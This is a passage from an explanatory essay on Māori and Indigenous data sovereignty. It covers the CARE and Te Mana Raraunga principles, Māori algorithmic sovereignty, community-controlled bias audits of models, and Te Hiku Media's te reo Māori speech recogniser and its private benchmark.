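Authority to control begins with recognising the tribe's rights and interests in the data. The tribe should also have the information it needs to run its own affairs ("data for governance") and a say over data that others hold ("governance of data"). The university would give the tribe the full results and follow its decision about who else could see them.

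Under the Responsibility principle, the university should build a respectful relationship with the tribe, help the tribe develop its own data skills, and ground the data in the tribe's language and culture. It might train residents to test the water and record each well under its traditional name.

Ethics covers justice, future use, and minimising harm while maximising benefit. Carroll and colleagues say Indigenous peoples themselves must assess the harms and benefits. The tribe might worry that a mining company would use the results years later to argue that the water was already polluted. The university could easily overlook this risk.

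An organisation must follow all four CARE principles. If the university trained residents but published the results against the tribe's wishes, it would not be following CARE.

Carroll and colleagues designed CARE to complement FAIR, with the slogan "Be FAIR and CARE". The two can work together because a dataset can be easy to find without being open to everyone. A public catalogue could describe the well tests and explain how to ask the tribe for access. West warns that organisations applying FAIR often overlook Indigenous rights, which can make data more open while weakening Indigenous control and consent.

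Local Contexts, an international initiative, provides digital tags as a practical tool. Communities use "labels" to state where material came from and how others should treat it, and researchers use "notices" to disclose that a people has an interest in the data. When New Zealand's Plant & Food Research assembled the first bilberry genome, it attached a notice because the samples came from the Sámi region of Finland. The tags create ethical obligations that courts cannot enforce.

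### The six principles of Te Mana Raraunga

The CARE workshop drew on the six principles that Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, set out in its 2018 brief. Each takes its name from a Māori concept.

Under the principle of *rangatiratanga*, or authority, Māori should control Māori data from collection to reuse and have the data they need to govern themselves. Organisations should store the data in New Zealand whenever possible. RNZ (2024) reported that the 2023 census was the first to have data released on a platform the government did not own. Iwi designed and operate the platform, Te Whata, and can upload their own data for private use. But most of its contents come from government agencies, so iwi have gained more control over access and analysis than over collection.

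*Whakapapa*, or genealogy, applies to data as well as people. A dataset should carry a record of who collected it, in what context and for what purpose, and its categories should serve Māori needs. Kukutai cites the government's annual count of public board members as a failure because it gives figures online by ethnicity or by gender, but not by both, so readers cannot easily see how many Māori women serve. The principle also requires people to consider how today's data decisions could harm later generations.

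*Whanaungatanga* concerns the obligations that come with kinship. Those who hold Māori data are accountable to the people it came from, and they must balance individuals' rights with those of their groups. Waatea News' *Ngāti Apakura Partners With Stats NZ to Reconnect Whānau Through Data* (2026) describes an iwi that is using data to find descendants scattered across the country. The iwi has a strong interest in finding them, but some descendants might not want to be found. Te Mana Raraunga says that collective rights will prevail "in some contexts" but does not list those contexts.

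*Kotahitanga*, or unity, means that Māori should benefit from data both individually and together. It includes training a Māori data workforce and building links with other Indigenous peoples. In October 2024 iwi received census figures on their members' income, household composition, and access to safe drinking water and electricity. Te Ao Māori News' *New Maori data release enables iwi to address housing needs* (2024) reports that the release came a week before the figures for the whole population. Iwi could use their data to plan housing for their own people.

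*Manaakitanga* is care and respect for others. Analysts should not stigmatise Māori, as policymakers did when they mistook high rates of hospital use for overuse. Organisations should also obtain "free, prior and informed consent". Less specific consent requires stronger governance. Kukutai argues that free, prior and informed consent is almost impossible when agencies continuously generate data from people's everyday dealings with them. The government plans to replace most of the census with data of this kind.

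Under *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), Māori decide which data is *tapu* (restricted) and which is *noa* (open), and tikanga guides how people protect and use the data. The iwi Te Whakatōhea put Local Contexts labels on the songs in its app, so anyone who uses the app can hear each song and learn which occasions it suits.

CARE and the Māori principles overlap heavily on authority and benefit. The Māori principles are more specific about storage, record-keeping and breaking data down into smaller groups, and they directly address conflicts between individuals and collectives. CARE has to suit thousands of peoples with different laws and customs, so each people has more to work out for itself.

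### Canada, Australia and the Pacific

First Nations in Canada developed the earliest of these frameworks, OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), in the 1990s. It applies to any collection of First Nations data, including research and programme evaluation. OCAP is more demanding than CARE about who holds the data. The university in the example could follow CARE while keeping the well data on its own server, as long as it accepted the tribe's decisions. Under OCAP, the tribe would also have a claim to hold the data. OCAP belongs to First Nations, and the CARE workshop consulted separate Inuit and Métis documents.

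In 2020, Canada's federal government allocated CA$73 million to the First Nations Information Governance Centre for a national data strategy, which includes regional centres to meet communities' own needs. Some First Nations that adopted OCAP have passed their own privacy laws.

In Australia, the Maiam nayri Wingara collective issued a statement on Indigenous data sovereignty after a 2018 summit in Canberra. A workbook from Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, a Māori research centre, cites the statement and bases data sovereignty on the sovereignty that Indigenous people never ceded. Under that argument, data rights need not depend on a treaty's wording, so it suits Australia, which has no national treaty comparable to Te Tiriti. The code of ethics of Australia's national institute for Indigenous studies requires researchers to follow both CARE and FAIR.

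Work on Pacific data sovereignty in New Zealand is less developed. The Pacific Data Sovereignty Network seeks a unified voice and collective guardianship for data about Pacific peoples living in the country, and has signed partnerships with Stats NZ and the Ministry for Pacific Peoples. In a smaller project, people from 13 Pacific nations reviewed Auckland Art Gallery's records of drawings from James Cook's third voyage. Elders corrected errors and added cultural context. The foreign ministry's *Maori Data Governance Strategy* says the ministry's thinking on Māori data can also inform its approach to Pacific data.

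The Māori argument does not transfer directly to Pacific peoples, because they are not a party to Te Tiriti. It is also harder to say whose laws should apply. Records about a Samoan family in Auckland might concern the family's village, the wider Samoan community in New Zealand and the independent state of Samoa. A single Pacific network could give very small communities such as Tokelauans more influence than they would have alone, but its larger members might outvote them.

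### The Māori Data Governance Model

Principles do not tell a government department what to change. Te Kāhui Raraunga published the Māori Data Governance Model in 2023 to give the public service more direction. It grew out of an agreement between iwi leaders and Stats NZ, and out of meetings in 2020 that included senior staff from 16 agencies. Māori experts then wrote the Model while officials studied what would help or obstruct it. It has eight *pou*, or pillars:

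| Pillar | What an agency should do |
|---|---|
| Capacity and workforce | Invest in Māori data expertise and leadership |
| Infrastructure | Make systems fit for Māori purposes, including decentralised storage |
| Collection | State a clear purpose, put Māori needs first and obtain consent |
| Protection | Secure privacy and Māori authority as well as the data itself |
| Access, sharing and repatriation | Set rules for sharing, return data to Māori and share the benefits |
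| Use and reuse | Seek collective as well as individual consent, and prioritise Māori questions |
| Quality and system integrity | Apply standards that Māori define, and monitor the results |
| Classification | Identify Māori data, including what is sensitive or significant to a particular iwi |

The Model covers data the government holds. It also calls for investment in a separate system outside government, where iwi and *hapū* (subtribes) would have sovereignty over their own data.

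West describes a study that turned the Model's pillars into 24 criteria and applied them to NZ COVID Tracer, the government's contact-tracing app. The app met seven, partly met eight and failed nine. These results show what a later app would need to change. The government launched the app in 2020, before the Model was published, so the results are not evidence that its designers ignored the Model.

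At the start of 2026, the Model was voluntary guidance. The Department of Internal Affairs directs agencies to it, and Payments NZ, which governs the country's core payment systems, adapted the pillars for its own use in *Māori Data Governance Pou* (2024). But in December 2025 Kukutai told the Waitangi Tribunal that the Crown had been reluctant to put Māori data sovereignty into practice, and relayed a call from iwi organisations for the Crown to implement the Model fully and immediately. Kukutai co-wrote the Model and was giving evidence for claimants, so she is not neutral. West, at the same university, also found that adoption was limited and depended on the goodwill of the organisations holding the data.

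Support has continued in other forms. *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that the Commissioner said in July 2026 that protecting privacy must go together with recognising Māori perspectives on data. Iwi leaders have also extended the Model to AI. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* reports that their framework recommends an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms agencies use. Neither development requires agencies to apply the Model, and Kukutai accepts that doing so would take considerable money and staff.

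### Principles without legal force

A fair objection is that an organisation can ignore all these principles without breaking the law. Royal Society Te Apārangi acknowledges that no legal framework properly recognises Māori rights in data. West warns that without mandatory standards, promises to follow the principles may remain symbolic.

Governments and funders can put the principles into effect without a new statute. An agency could write them into its contracts with software suppliers, and New Zealand's Health Research Council has already included them in its policies on Māori health research. Judges may also consider the ideas behind them. In 2021 the High Court discussed Te Tiriti, tikanga and Māori data sovereignty in a case about officials' discretion to disclose Māori data to Māori groups. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner said the court's discussion would inform its approach.

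These methods work only on organisations that need public money, a contract or an official decision. An overseas company that has already copied Māori text from the web may need none of them. Participants in the 2020 meetings concluded that legislation would probably be needed, and that recognising Tiriti rights over data would require support from several political parties.

### Who speaks for a people?

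A people cannot easily exercise authority over its data if nobody agrees on who represents it. Māori belong to many iwi and hapū, and some do not know their tribal connections. Te Mana Raraunga is an advocacy network, while Te Kāhui Raraunga answers to iwi leaders, who may not represent Māori with no ties to an iwi. Even a list of recognised iwi can leave people out. Many Ngāti Apakura families were displaced and absorbed into neighbouring iwi, so a researcher who consulted only those iwi would have asked the wrong leaders.

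Carroll and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing Indigenous nations, which hold sovereign rights, from organisations such as health providers, charities and businesses, which do not. A Māori health provider's approval of a study is therefore useful advice, but not the consent of an iwi. The Model's classification pillar would also help by identifying the data that is especially important to each group. An iwi would decide about its own genealogies, and a national Māori body might decide about national health statistics.

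Disputes would remain, as they do in any political community. New Zealand's government makes decisions about national data on behalf of citizens who voted against it, and few people conclude that the country has no right to govern data. But citizens know who their government is and can vote it out. If a Māori body had authority over national data, Māori, including those who live far from their iwi, would need comparable ways to challenge its decisions.

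### The cost to open science

Restrictions on sharing can slow research. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists around the world shared genetic sequences of the virus, which helped them track its evolution and develop vaccines. In 2023, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which hosts the CARE principles, published 12 data rights, including a right to refuse some uses of data. If communities often refused, researchers would have less data and might find it harder to check one another's results.

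Supporters such as Kukutai reply that Māori authority over data does not prevent Māori from sharing it with the Crown or anyone else, provided that Māori decide what to share and on what terms. Iwi control might also produce more data. Kukutai describes an iwi-led collection pilot in the 2023 census as a success, and cites a report that Māori participation reached up to 92% in the pilot area. But iwi also collected the data, so the use of local collectors may have contributed as much to this result as iwi control over the data.

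Refusal would most affect knowledge about the smallest groups. If an island community of 1,500 withdrew from a national health dataset, the national averages would barely change, but outsiders could no longer calculate the island's rates. The community could still analyse its own records if it had the staff and money, which is why both CARE and the Māori principles include training.

### Do groups have rights?

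Some people accept that patients have rights over their records but deny that an iwi has any. They argue that only individuals can suffer harm, so data law should protect individuals and let each person decide how their data is used. In their view, giving the group a say would merely let some people control information about others.

Individual consent cannot protect everything individuals care about. A singer who posts a restricted chant online makes it public even if the other members of the iwi object. A table that stigmatises an iwi can harm members whose records are not in it. Even someone who thinks that only individuals matter could support collective decisions, because members have a shared interest that none of them can protect alone. The law also gives rights to other collectives, such as companies and states.

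This reply works best for data about the group as a whole, and is weaker when the group wants to overrule a member about information that is mostly her own. Suppose a Māori woman with a rare illness wants to give her medical records to a researcher, and her iwi objects. If the records include her genome, they also reveal something about her relatives, so they have a reason to be involved. But the iwi's interest is much smaller if the records contain only her blood pressure and prescriptions, and it is hard to see why its objection should then outweigh her choice.

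## What data sovereignty asks of someone who tests a model

Māori algorithmic sovereignty extends the claims of Māori data sovereignty to models. A hospital could store its Māori records as Te Mana Raraunga asks and still run them through a model that no Māori person had helped to design or check. Brown and colleagues define Māori algorithmic sovereignty as the idea that algorithms are subject to Māori laws and governance if they use Māori data, or if people apply them to Māori or to environments in which Māori have rights and interests. Under this definition, face recognition software that contains no Māori data would be covered once a New Zealand shop used it on Māori customers.

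Here, "algorithm" includes the computation, the reasons for building a system, its design and inputs, how staff interpret its outputs, and the decisions that follow. A review of the hospital model would cover both the risk scores and the choice to offer home visits.

### What the algorithmic principles add

Brown and colleagues keep the six Māori data principles but change some of the rules under them.

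| Rule for data | Rule for algorithms | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Transparency | Explain who is involved, why, and with what data before anyone applies the algorithm |
| Disaggregation | Data relationship | Track how the algorithm uses Māori data, and follow the data principles |
| Future use | Sustainability | Show long-term benefits to Māori, including environmental ones |
| Connection | Solidarity | Support Māori to work with other groups that face discrimination from algorithms |
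| None | Redress | Let Māori challenge an output, through a process set up during development |
| None | Privacy | Consider the privacy of groups as well as individuals, including when releasing outputs |

*Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023), Tikanga in Technology's two-page summary, surprisingly drops disaggregation from the list, even though a bias audit depends on it. The requirement still applies indirectly because developers must follow the data principles, but someone who read only the summary would find no instruction to break results down by group.

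Te Mana Raraunga promotes the principles on its website, in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty, AI & Algorithms*. They have no more legal force than the data principles, and Brown and colleagues accept that they may or may not increase Māori participation.

### A method that begins with measurement

The method that Brown and colleagues propose looks for "colonising bias", meaning prejudice or injustice that results from colonisation and harms an Indigenous group. The investigator must first measure whether the algorithm produces biased outcomes and how large the bias is. If it does, three steps follow:

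1. Structure: identify the main components of the system, from motives to decisions, and whether they contain colonising bias.
2. Framework: use the six principles to write questions about each component, and use the answers to find and fix the causes.
3. Post-analysis: measure the bias again and compare the repaired system with the old one.

Typical questions for the second step are who defined the system's purpose, what those people owe to Māori, and whether Māori can change the purpose. The investigator writes new questions for each system because the researchers' earlier, more rigid framework worked well for some algorithms but was much harder to apply to others.

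When a group is small, the investigation may end at the initial measurement. In the hospital audit, the smaller group has ten returning patients, so an auditor who required statistical significance would drop the investigation about five times in six, even if the true gap were 15 points. The paper leaves the choice of statistical method open, so she could instead proceed whenever the confidence interval includes a serious gap.

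The post-analysis has the same weakness. The model missed four of the ten returning patients in the smaller group. Suppose engineers repair it so well that it finds all four and still finds the other six. If the repair really made no difference, each changed result would be equally likely to be an improvement or a deterioration. The chance that all four would go in the same direction is

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

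Even a perfect repair would not be statistically significant. At least six patients' results would have to change, all in the same direction.

### Reviewing a model without proof of bias

Reviewers can find some causes of bias without any test cases. A reviewer could discover label bias by asking what the developers trained the model to predict, while comparing error rates would not reveal it. Starting the review early is most justified for small groups, because their data are the least likely to provide statistical proof of bias.

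The principles also support starting early. They give Māori a right to take part in a system's design whatever its error rates, and Brown and colleagues would rather build tikanga into new algorithms than repair old ones. A follow-up, *Assessing Indigenous Sovereignty in Operationalized Algorithmic Systems* (Brown, Rickus-Graham and Ritchie, 2025), covers algorithms already in use in the public sector. According to Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026), Karaitiana Taiuru's framework helps Māori communities judge whether an AI system is consistent with tikanga and data sovereignty. A system could be inconsistent with either one even if its error rates were equally low for everyone.

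Reviewers can find something questionable in almost any system, and without measurements they may spend months fixing a minor fault. Reviews also take up the time of a small number of Māori experts. A hospital could start with the models whose errors would do the most harm and use each review to decide what to measure. It should not report a reviewer's concern as a measured disparity.

### One evaluation from start to finish

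Suppose the smaller group in the hospital example is Māori, and the auditor wants to retest the model on 300 Māori records, about 100 of them from patients who returned to hospital.

She needs permission before she extracts any records. The consent rule covers the development and use of an algorithm, and it applies to any Māori community affected. The hospital should therefore already have asked for consent to use the model. To make an informed decision about the test, the community would need to know who is paying for it and what the hospital will do if the test finds a gap.

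Patients gave their ethnicity for health care, so using those labels to test a model is a new purpose. Kirikowhai Mikaere of Te Kāhui Raraunga told RNZ that people had provided data without really giving permission for its use in AI. If the auditor asks patients their ethnicity again to correct the records, she should tell them about the test. The official *Māori data and AI guidance for business* on data.govt.nz advises considering how any collection and use of data will benefit Māori. Here the hospital could promise to lower the threshold for home visits if the model misses too many Māori patients.

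The inputs and outputs should stay in New Zealand whenever possible. This is difficult if the vendor runs the model on servers abroad, because every test case would leave the country. The New Zealand government's *Māori, Pacific Peoples, ethnic communities and GenAI* advises agencies to ask providers which country they handle data in and to understand that country's laws. The auditor could avoid sending test cases abroad by using the risk scores the hospital stored when it treated the patients.

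Māori authority extends to design and interpretation, so Māori representatives should help choose the metric before anyone sees the results. The auditor might care mainly about missed patients, but a family with bad experiences of officials might also object to unnecessary home visits, which would make the false positive rate important too.

Māori representatives should see the results at least as early as the hospital does, because Brown and colleagues want people to treat outputs about Māori with the same care as Māori data. This could apply to the audit's own figures. A false negative rate describes the model as much as the patients, whereas the share of patients who returned to hospital is mainly a fact about the patients. The community might allow publication of the error rates but not of that share. The auditor would then have to leave out the selection rate as well, because readers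 could otherwise calculate

share who return = (selection rate − false positive rate)/(1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

With the original figures of 23.3%, 5% and 40%, this gives 33.3%, exactly the share she had agreed to withhold.

Under the rule for publication, Māori decide which inputs and outputs are restricted. Read literally, this lets a community withhold the whole audit.

None of the rules mentions deletion, but a right to control data implies some say over how long others keep it. If the auditor deletes the records immediately, nobody can check her work or use it to support a complaint. She could delete them after an agreed period for complaints and keep only the code and the counts. The agreement should also stop the developer from training the model on the test records, because deleting the records later would not remove what the model had learned from them.

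Before patients can get redress, someone has to find the ones the model got wrong. An auditor who works with anonymous records cannot do this, so the hospital or a Māori health provider would have to hold the key that links records to names. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) recommends complaint procedures for groups as well as individuals. A single patient can show that her own score was wrong, but she could hardly show that the model misses Māori more often than other patients, which an iwi with the audit results might be able to do.

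### The argument for a right to refuse

These requirements create a conflict between measuring bias and respecting Māori authority:

1. Measuring a model's bias against Māori requires labelled data about Māori.
2. That data is Māori data.
3. Māori data is subject to Māori authority.
4. A tester therefore needs the agreement of that authority, which may refuse.

An auditor needs labelled data to measure error rates, but some tests don't require it. She could invent a patient, change only the ethnicity field and see whether the score changes. With the PREDICT heart equations, this would show how much being Māori raises the estimated risk, but she would need the outcomes of real patients to check whether the increase is accurate.

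The records count as Māori data because the usual definition includes anything about or from Māori people. Removing the names, or even the ethnicity field, does not change where the records came from.

The main dispute is whether Māori data is subject to Māori authority, and current law supports only a weaker claim. Dayle Takitimu, the New Zealand Human Rights Commission's Indigenous rights governance partner, discusses the 2021 High Court case on disclosing Māori data in a foreword to the Commission's report. She reads the case as confirming that officials must follow Te Tiriti when they use a statutory power that affects Māori interests, even if the statute does not mention it. She concludes that the Crown must engage with Māori in decisions about AI. That duty is weaker than a duty to obtain consent, and it would not obviously bind a private auditor.

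Even if Māori have authority over the data, a tester may not need a separate agreement for each audit. An iwi could give standing permission for any bias audit that meets its conditions. The iwi might also have a duty to allow some tests. The United Nations (2025) expert study finds support in the UN declaration for Indigenous control of data, but also for collecting data to improve Indigenous peoples' social and economic conditions. RNZ reports that Te Kāhui Raraunga's own AI framework calls for regular monitoring for bias.

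The argument therefore supports a right to refuse a particular test or tester, but it is a much weaker reason to prevent all testing of a model already in use.

### Harm that nobody measures

The most serious objection is that a refusal could protect a harmful model, because nobody would have the figures to prove the harm.

Under the algorithmic principles, however, the community could also refuse the model. The harm would continue only if the hospital respected the community's refusal of the test but ignored its refusal of the model. Te Kāhui Raraunga's framework likewise includes the ability to leave or change a system if prejudice emerges. Refusing the model is a less satisfactory answer if it helps most patients, because they would lose that help if the hospital withdrew it.

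A community may also refuse a test because of who would run it. In Hill's report, Amber Craig warns that Māori communities lose the value of their data when they keep giving it to organisations that do not care about them. A community with this concern might reject the vendor's auditor but accept a Māori health provider running the same code.

### Members who disagree

Some Māori patients may want to take part even though the body that represents them has refused. Te Mana Raraunga lists collective versus individual consent among the questions that data governance must address. The people most likely to disagree with the decision may have had the least influence on it. King (2026), in *Poipoia Te Kākano Kia Puāwai*, found that the literature on Māori data sovereignty pays less attention to the priorities of young, disabled and *takatāpui* Māori (people of diverse genders and sexualities).

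An audit that used only volunteers would respect patients' choices but might mislead everyone else. Suppose 60 of the 100 Māori patients who returned to hospital agree to take part, and the model missed 12 of them, or 20%. The miss rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 12%, if the model missed none of the other 40, to 52%, if it missed them all. Readers would still probably take 20% as the Māori rate.

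Individuals have a stronger claim to information about their own treatment. A patient should be able to see her score and challenge it whatever her iwi thinks of the audit, and the redress rule gives her that right. Publishing a rate for all Māori affects people who did not volunteer, so the collective has a better reason to be involved in deciding whether to publish it.

### The auditor's independence

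If a community can block publication after seeing the results, readers cannot tell whether the published audits are typical. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of many communities, and auditors test it on 50 people in each. The average published rate will be about 7.3% if communities block every result above 10%, and about 12.9% if they block every result below 10%. A community might hide a bad result for fear of stigma, or publicise it to get the model changed.

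A hospital or vendor with a veto would cause the same distortion. Māori control is also not the reason so little information is public now. According to *Re-Engineering New Zealand Government Guidance for Trustworthy AI System Delivery*, no government agency has published a completed algorithm impact assessment (a review of a system's likely effects). Māori advocates have themselves asked for more independent oversight. Te Mana Raraunga's *Submission on the Algorithm charter* (2020) criticised the government's voluntary charter for letting agencies set up their own accountability processes without it.

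The best protection is to agree on publication before the test begins. The agreement could specify which rates the auditor will publish and when, and give the community time to add its own interpretation. The community could withhold a table that would identify people or reveal restricted knowledge, but not one that was merely embarrassing. If it withheld anything, the auditor would say so. This limits the community's authority after the results arrive, but it would have accepted that limit freely, as a state does when it signs a treaty.

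The *Tuhi Rangi (Council Order) of the Kāhui Rangatira* (2025), a template for setting up a council to govern a Māori community's data and knowledge, is one model for the community's side of such an agreement. The council reaches decisions by consensus and should promote the use of data for the community's benefit. Under the scheme the template belongs to, the council authorises uses of the data and also decides whether and how people interpret it. An auditor could let the council authorise her use of the data and remain independent. But if it also controlled interpretation, it would have the final say over her conclusions, unless the agreement let both sides publish their own.

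### Testing inside a controlled environment

An auditor does not need to take records away in order to calculate error rates. The test could instead work like this:

1. The auditor and the community agree on the measures, and the auditor writes the code.
2. The hospital sends risk scores and outcomes to a secure server that a Māori organisation controls.
3. The organisation adds the ethnicity labels and runs the code.
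4. Its staff check that the results do not identify anyone.
5. The auditor receives the four counts for each group: patients who returned and those who did not, flagged and not flagged.

These counts are enough to calculate selection rates, both error rates and their confidence intervals. If the organisation rounds small counts for privacy, the code should calculate the intervals before rounding. Checking calibration would also require counts for each range of scores. To find out why the model missed a patient, someone would have to read the patient's notes inside the secure environment.

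The auditor gives up some independence because she has to trust the organisation's labels and files. She can compare the totals with the hospital's, and a second analyst could rerun the code. The vendor does not have to hand over its model, since the hospital already has the scores.

In New Zealand, researchers already have controlled access to government data through the national linked database, under the "Five Safes": safe people, projects, settings, data and outputs. Stats NZ describes working with iwi leaders and officials to add a Māori perspective to these rules, but it still runs the database, so the community does not control access. Te Pā Tūwatawata, the iwi-led storage network, would be closer to what the principles require if it could host such a test.

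### Provenance labels and the IEEE standard

People can easily lose track of an agreement when others take over a dataset. Five years after the hospital audit, another team could find the 300 records and not know that the patients had agreed to only one test. The remedy is provenance, a record of where data came from, how it has moved and how people have changed it.

In November 2025, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large professional body that sets technical standards, published *Recommended Practice for Provenance of Indigenous Peoples' Data*. The standard defines common parameters for recording Indigenous peoples' connections to data and supports their role in decisions about its current and future use. It covers old collections as well as new ones, according to *IEEE Provenance*, a page by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance. The working group began in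 2020 and held two consultation webinars in 2023.

For the hospital's test set, a useful record would name the hospital, the communities that gave permission, the purpose they agreed to, the person who corrected the ethnicity labels and the deletion date. The standard also treats devices, applications and algorithms as "data actors", but leaves people responsible for what those actors do with data (Native Nations Institute, *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process*, 2025). A vendor whose software automatically copied the test records into a training set would still be responsible for the copying.

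Local Contexts labels and notices are one way to attach such information. Jane Anderson, who co-founded the project, was vice chair of the group that wrote the standard. She had seen the names of copyright holders replace those of Indigenous peoples in records of photographs and recordings. An auditor could attach a label to the table of error rates as well as to the patient records, since people are more likely to copy the table.

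A complete provenance record doesn't mean that anyone consented, since it might show only that nobody asked permission. The standard is also a recommended practice, so a company can ignore it. When a community is very small, a note that 12 records came from Tokelauan patients at one clinic could help a reader identify those patients, so the public version of the provenance record might have to be less detailed than the one the community keeps.

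The standard could still lead to larger samples. Randall Akee, the working group's secretary, told the Native Nations Institute that people may be more willing to take part in research if they know there are protections on later uses of their data. Auditors could test this by offering some communities a full provenance record and a deletion date, then comparing how many people agree to take part with and without the offer.

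## Community-led evaluation

A community can control its data during a test and still have no say in what the test measures. In community-led evaluation, the people a system affects make five decisions:

1. What to test
2. What counts as a right answer
3. Which errors matter most
4. Who judges the system's output
5. Who controls the results

Suppose a company wants to sell an Auckland clinic a tool that transcribes conversations in Samoan. Asking Samoan leaders to comment on the test plan is consultation, and the company can ignore their advice. If it pays Samoan speakers to mark the transcripts, the company still writes the marking guide and owns the marks. The Māori volunteers in the Identity Check evaluation had even less influence, because they provided their faces for the test but did not judge the results.

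In participatory design, community members help design the product. They don't necessarily have a role in testing it, and a community can lead the evaluation of a product it didn't help design. Few evaluations let the community make all five decisions, so identifying who made each one is usually more informative than arguing about whether the evaluation was community-led.

Algorithmic sovereignty gives Māori a claim to make these decisions. There is also a practical reason for the community to lead, since outsiders who don't speak a language well cannot reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one.

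### Munn's five tests

Munn (2023), in *The five tests*, applies to AI a method that the Māori scholar Hirini Moko Mead developed for judging new and contentious issues, such as genetic engineering:

1. Tapu: does the system breach a restriction? Karaitiana Taiuru's example is a face recognition database that stores images of the dead, who are highly tapu, together with images of the living.
2. Mauri (life force): would the system strengthen or damage the life of people and places?
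3. Take-utu-ea: if the system causes a breach (*take*), what response (*utu*) would resolve it (*ea*)? A developer might remove training data or pay compensation.
4. Precedent: do traditional stories or past events offer guidance?
5. Principles: if the other tests do not settle the matter, does the system support kinship, care for others and people's *mana* (standing), and is it *tika* (right)?

For the second test, Munn suggests a scoring method that researchers developed for water projects. Participants score a project from −2 (destroys mauri) to +2 (enhances it) for the ecosystem, the hapū, the community and the family. In one case they gave these a weight of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Suppose a transcription tool scores −1 for the ecosystem because of the electricity it uses, +2 for the hapū, and +1 for both the community and the family. Its total is

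0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = +0.5

If the participants had given the ecosystem a weight of 70% and the others 10% each, the total would have been −0.3, so the choice of weights can determine whether the tool passes.

Munn also suggests weighting the five tests by their importance to the developer and the users. The developer would then influence the verdict, so an evaluation can use Māori concepts throughout without being community-led. Munn recognises the related danger that companies will pick a few Indigenous principles for prestige without real commitment to them. Waatea News describes Taiuru's framework, *He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi*, as one for Māori organisations, iwi and communities to use themselves.

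Mead says his method produces a position, not the definitive position, so two iwi could reach different verdicts on the same system. A system could also pass all five tests and still make many mistakes.

### Methods from the Pacific

Hawaiian educators have worked on a related problem, the use of AI in school assessments. *Bridging Psychometric and Content Development Practices with AI* (2025) presents a community-based workflow for the Kaiapuni Assessment of Educational Outcomes, a Hawaiian-language assessment programme. The workflow starts from a statistical analysis of the assessments and follows a policy that prioritises cultural sovereignty, care of data and human expertise.

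An evaluator could adapt this approach for models by first giving the questions to fluent speakers and discarding any whose official answer they rejected. She would then test the model only on questions the community considered fair.

*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) applied participatory design to AI auditing by having educators in Hawaiʻi help design the audit tools. Whether an audit with those tools is community-led depends on who uses them and who controls the findings.

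Researchers in Tonga, Samoa, Fiji and their migrant communities often use *talanoa*, a conversation without a fixed list of questions. Samoan patients and interpreters could talk through the clinic's transcripts this way. They might raise a problem that isn't in any marking guide, such as a transcript that drops the respectful forms people use with elders.

### How Te Hiku Media built a speech recogniser

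Te Hiku Media is a radio and technology organisation in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand. It belongs to five iwi. Its archive includes interviews with elders who grew up speaking te reo Māori (the Māori language), and the organisation wanted software that could transcribe these interviews.

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with text. To collect these, Te Hiku ran a campaign called Kōrero Māori. NVIDIA, which supplies some of Te Hiku's software, reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases in ten days. The campaign produced more than 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes per person. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) says this was enough to build the first speech recogniser for te reo Māori.

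Te Hiku Media collected the recordings under its Kaitiakitanga licence, which allows it to use them only for the benefit of Māori. In a version of the licence for recordings uploaded to its transcription platform, Te Hiku states that whoever submits data remains its guardian and may make it available to improve the service, as tikanga allows. Munn reports that Te Hiku refused an American technology company's offer to buy its speech data.

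OpenAI instead used 680,000 hours of audio from the web for Whisper, its speech recogniser, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori (Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*). That is only 0.2% of the total, but more than four times as much Māori speech as Te Hiku's campaign produced. *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Willison, 2023) quotes Te Hiku's language project, Papa Reo, asking where OpenAI got Indigenous data and who gave it the right to use it.

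### Word error rate and Te Taumata

Researchers usually score speech recognisers by their word error rate, the number of substituted, dropped and inserted words divided by the number spoken. Suppose a speaker says "Kei te whakarongo au ki te reo" (I am listening to the language), and the recogniser writes "Kei te haka rongo au ki reo". It has replaced "whakarongo" with "haka", inserted "rongo" and dropped the second "te". With three errors in seven words, the word error rate is 43%.

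A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing systems. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, describes Te Taumata, a benchmark that Te Hiku built itself. The benchmark contains 4,835 sentences from 37 speakers. One language specialist transcribed each recording and a senior specialist checked it, and the two discussed any passage that was hard to make out.

The most important part of the benchmark, Native Sound, has four speakers born before 1930, most of whom learned Māori in homes without English. Other parts cover younger speakers, New Zealand English, and people who switch between the two languages.

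The word error rate of Te Hiku's speech recogniser fell from 27% to 10% as Te Hiku changed the design and increased the training data from about 400 hours to 5,000. Duncan and colleagues compare the recogniser with two versions of Whisper and with MMS, a recogniser from Meta. Te Hiku's model has 120 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), compared with 1,550 million for Whisper and 1,000 million for MMS. Scoop (2024) reports 92% accuracy for Te Hiku's tools and calls them the best in the world.

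Te Hiku keeps Te Taumata private to protect the language community's sovereignty, so outsiders cannot rerun the comparison. Te Hiku also builds one of the speech recognisers it compares, so the evaluation is community-controlled but not independent. A second Māori organisation could strengthen the evidence by running the same test.

When Te Hiku's recogniser improved on Native Sound, it became slightly worse for some younger speakers and for bilingual speech. Te Hiku accepted this trade-off because it wants learners to follow its elders' way of speaking. Duncan and colleagues say that younger speakers and adult learners are the largest groups and the most likely to use the technology, so a company trying to please the most users would probably have chosen differently.

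RNZ reports that Te Hiku's use of one set of archive recordings is subject to conditions, including a review of how well Te Hiku's tools handle dialect and names no longer in use. A name counts as a single word in the error rate, although a family searching for an ancestor may care only about that name.

### The recogniser Te Hiku held back

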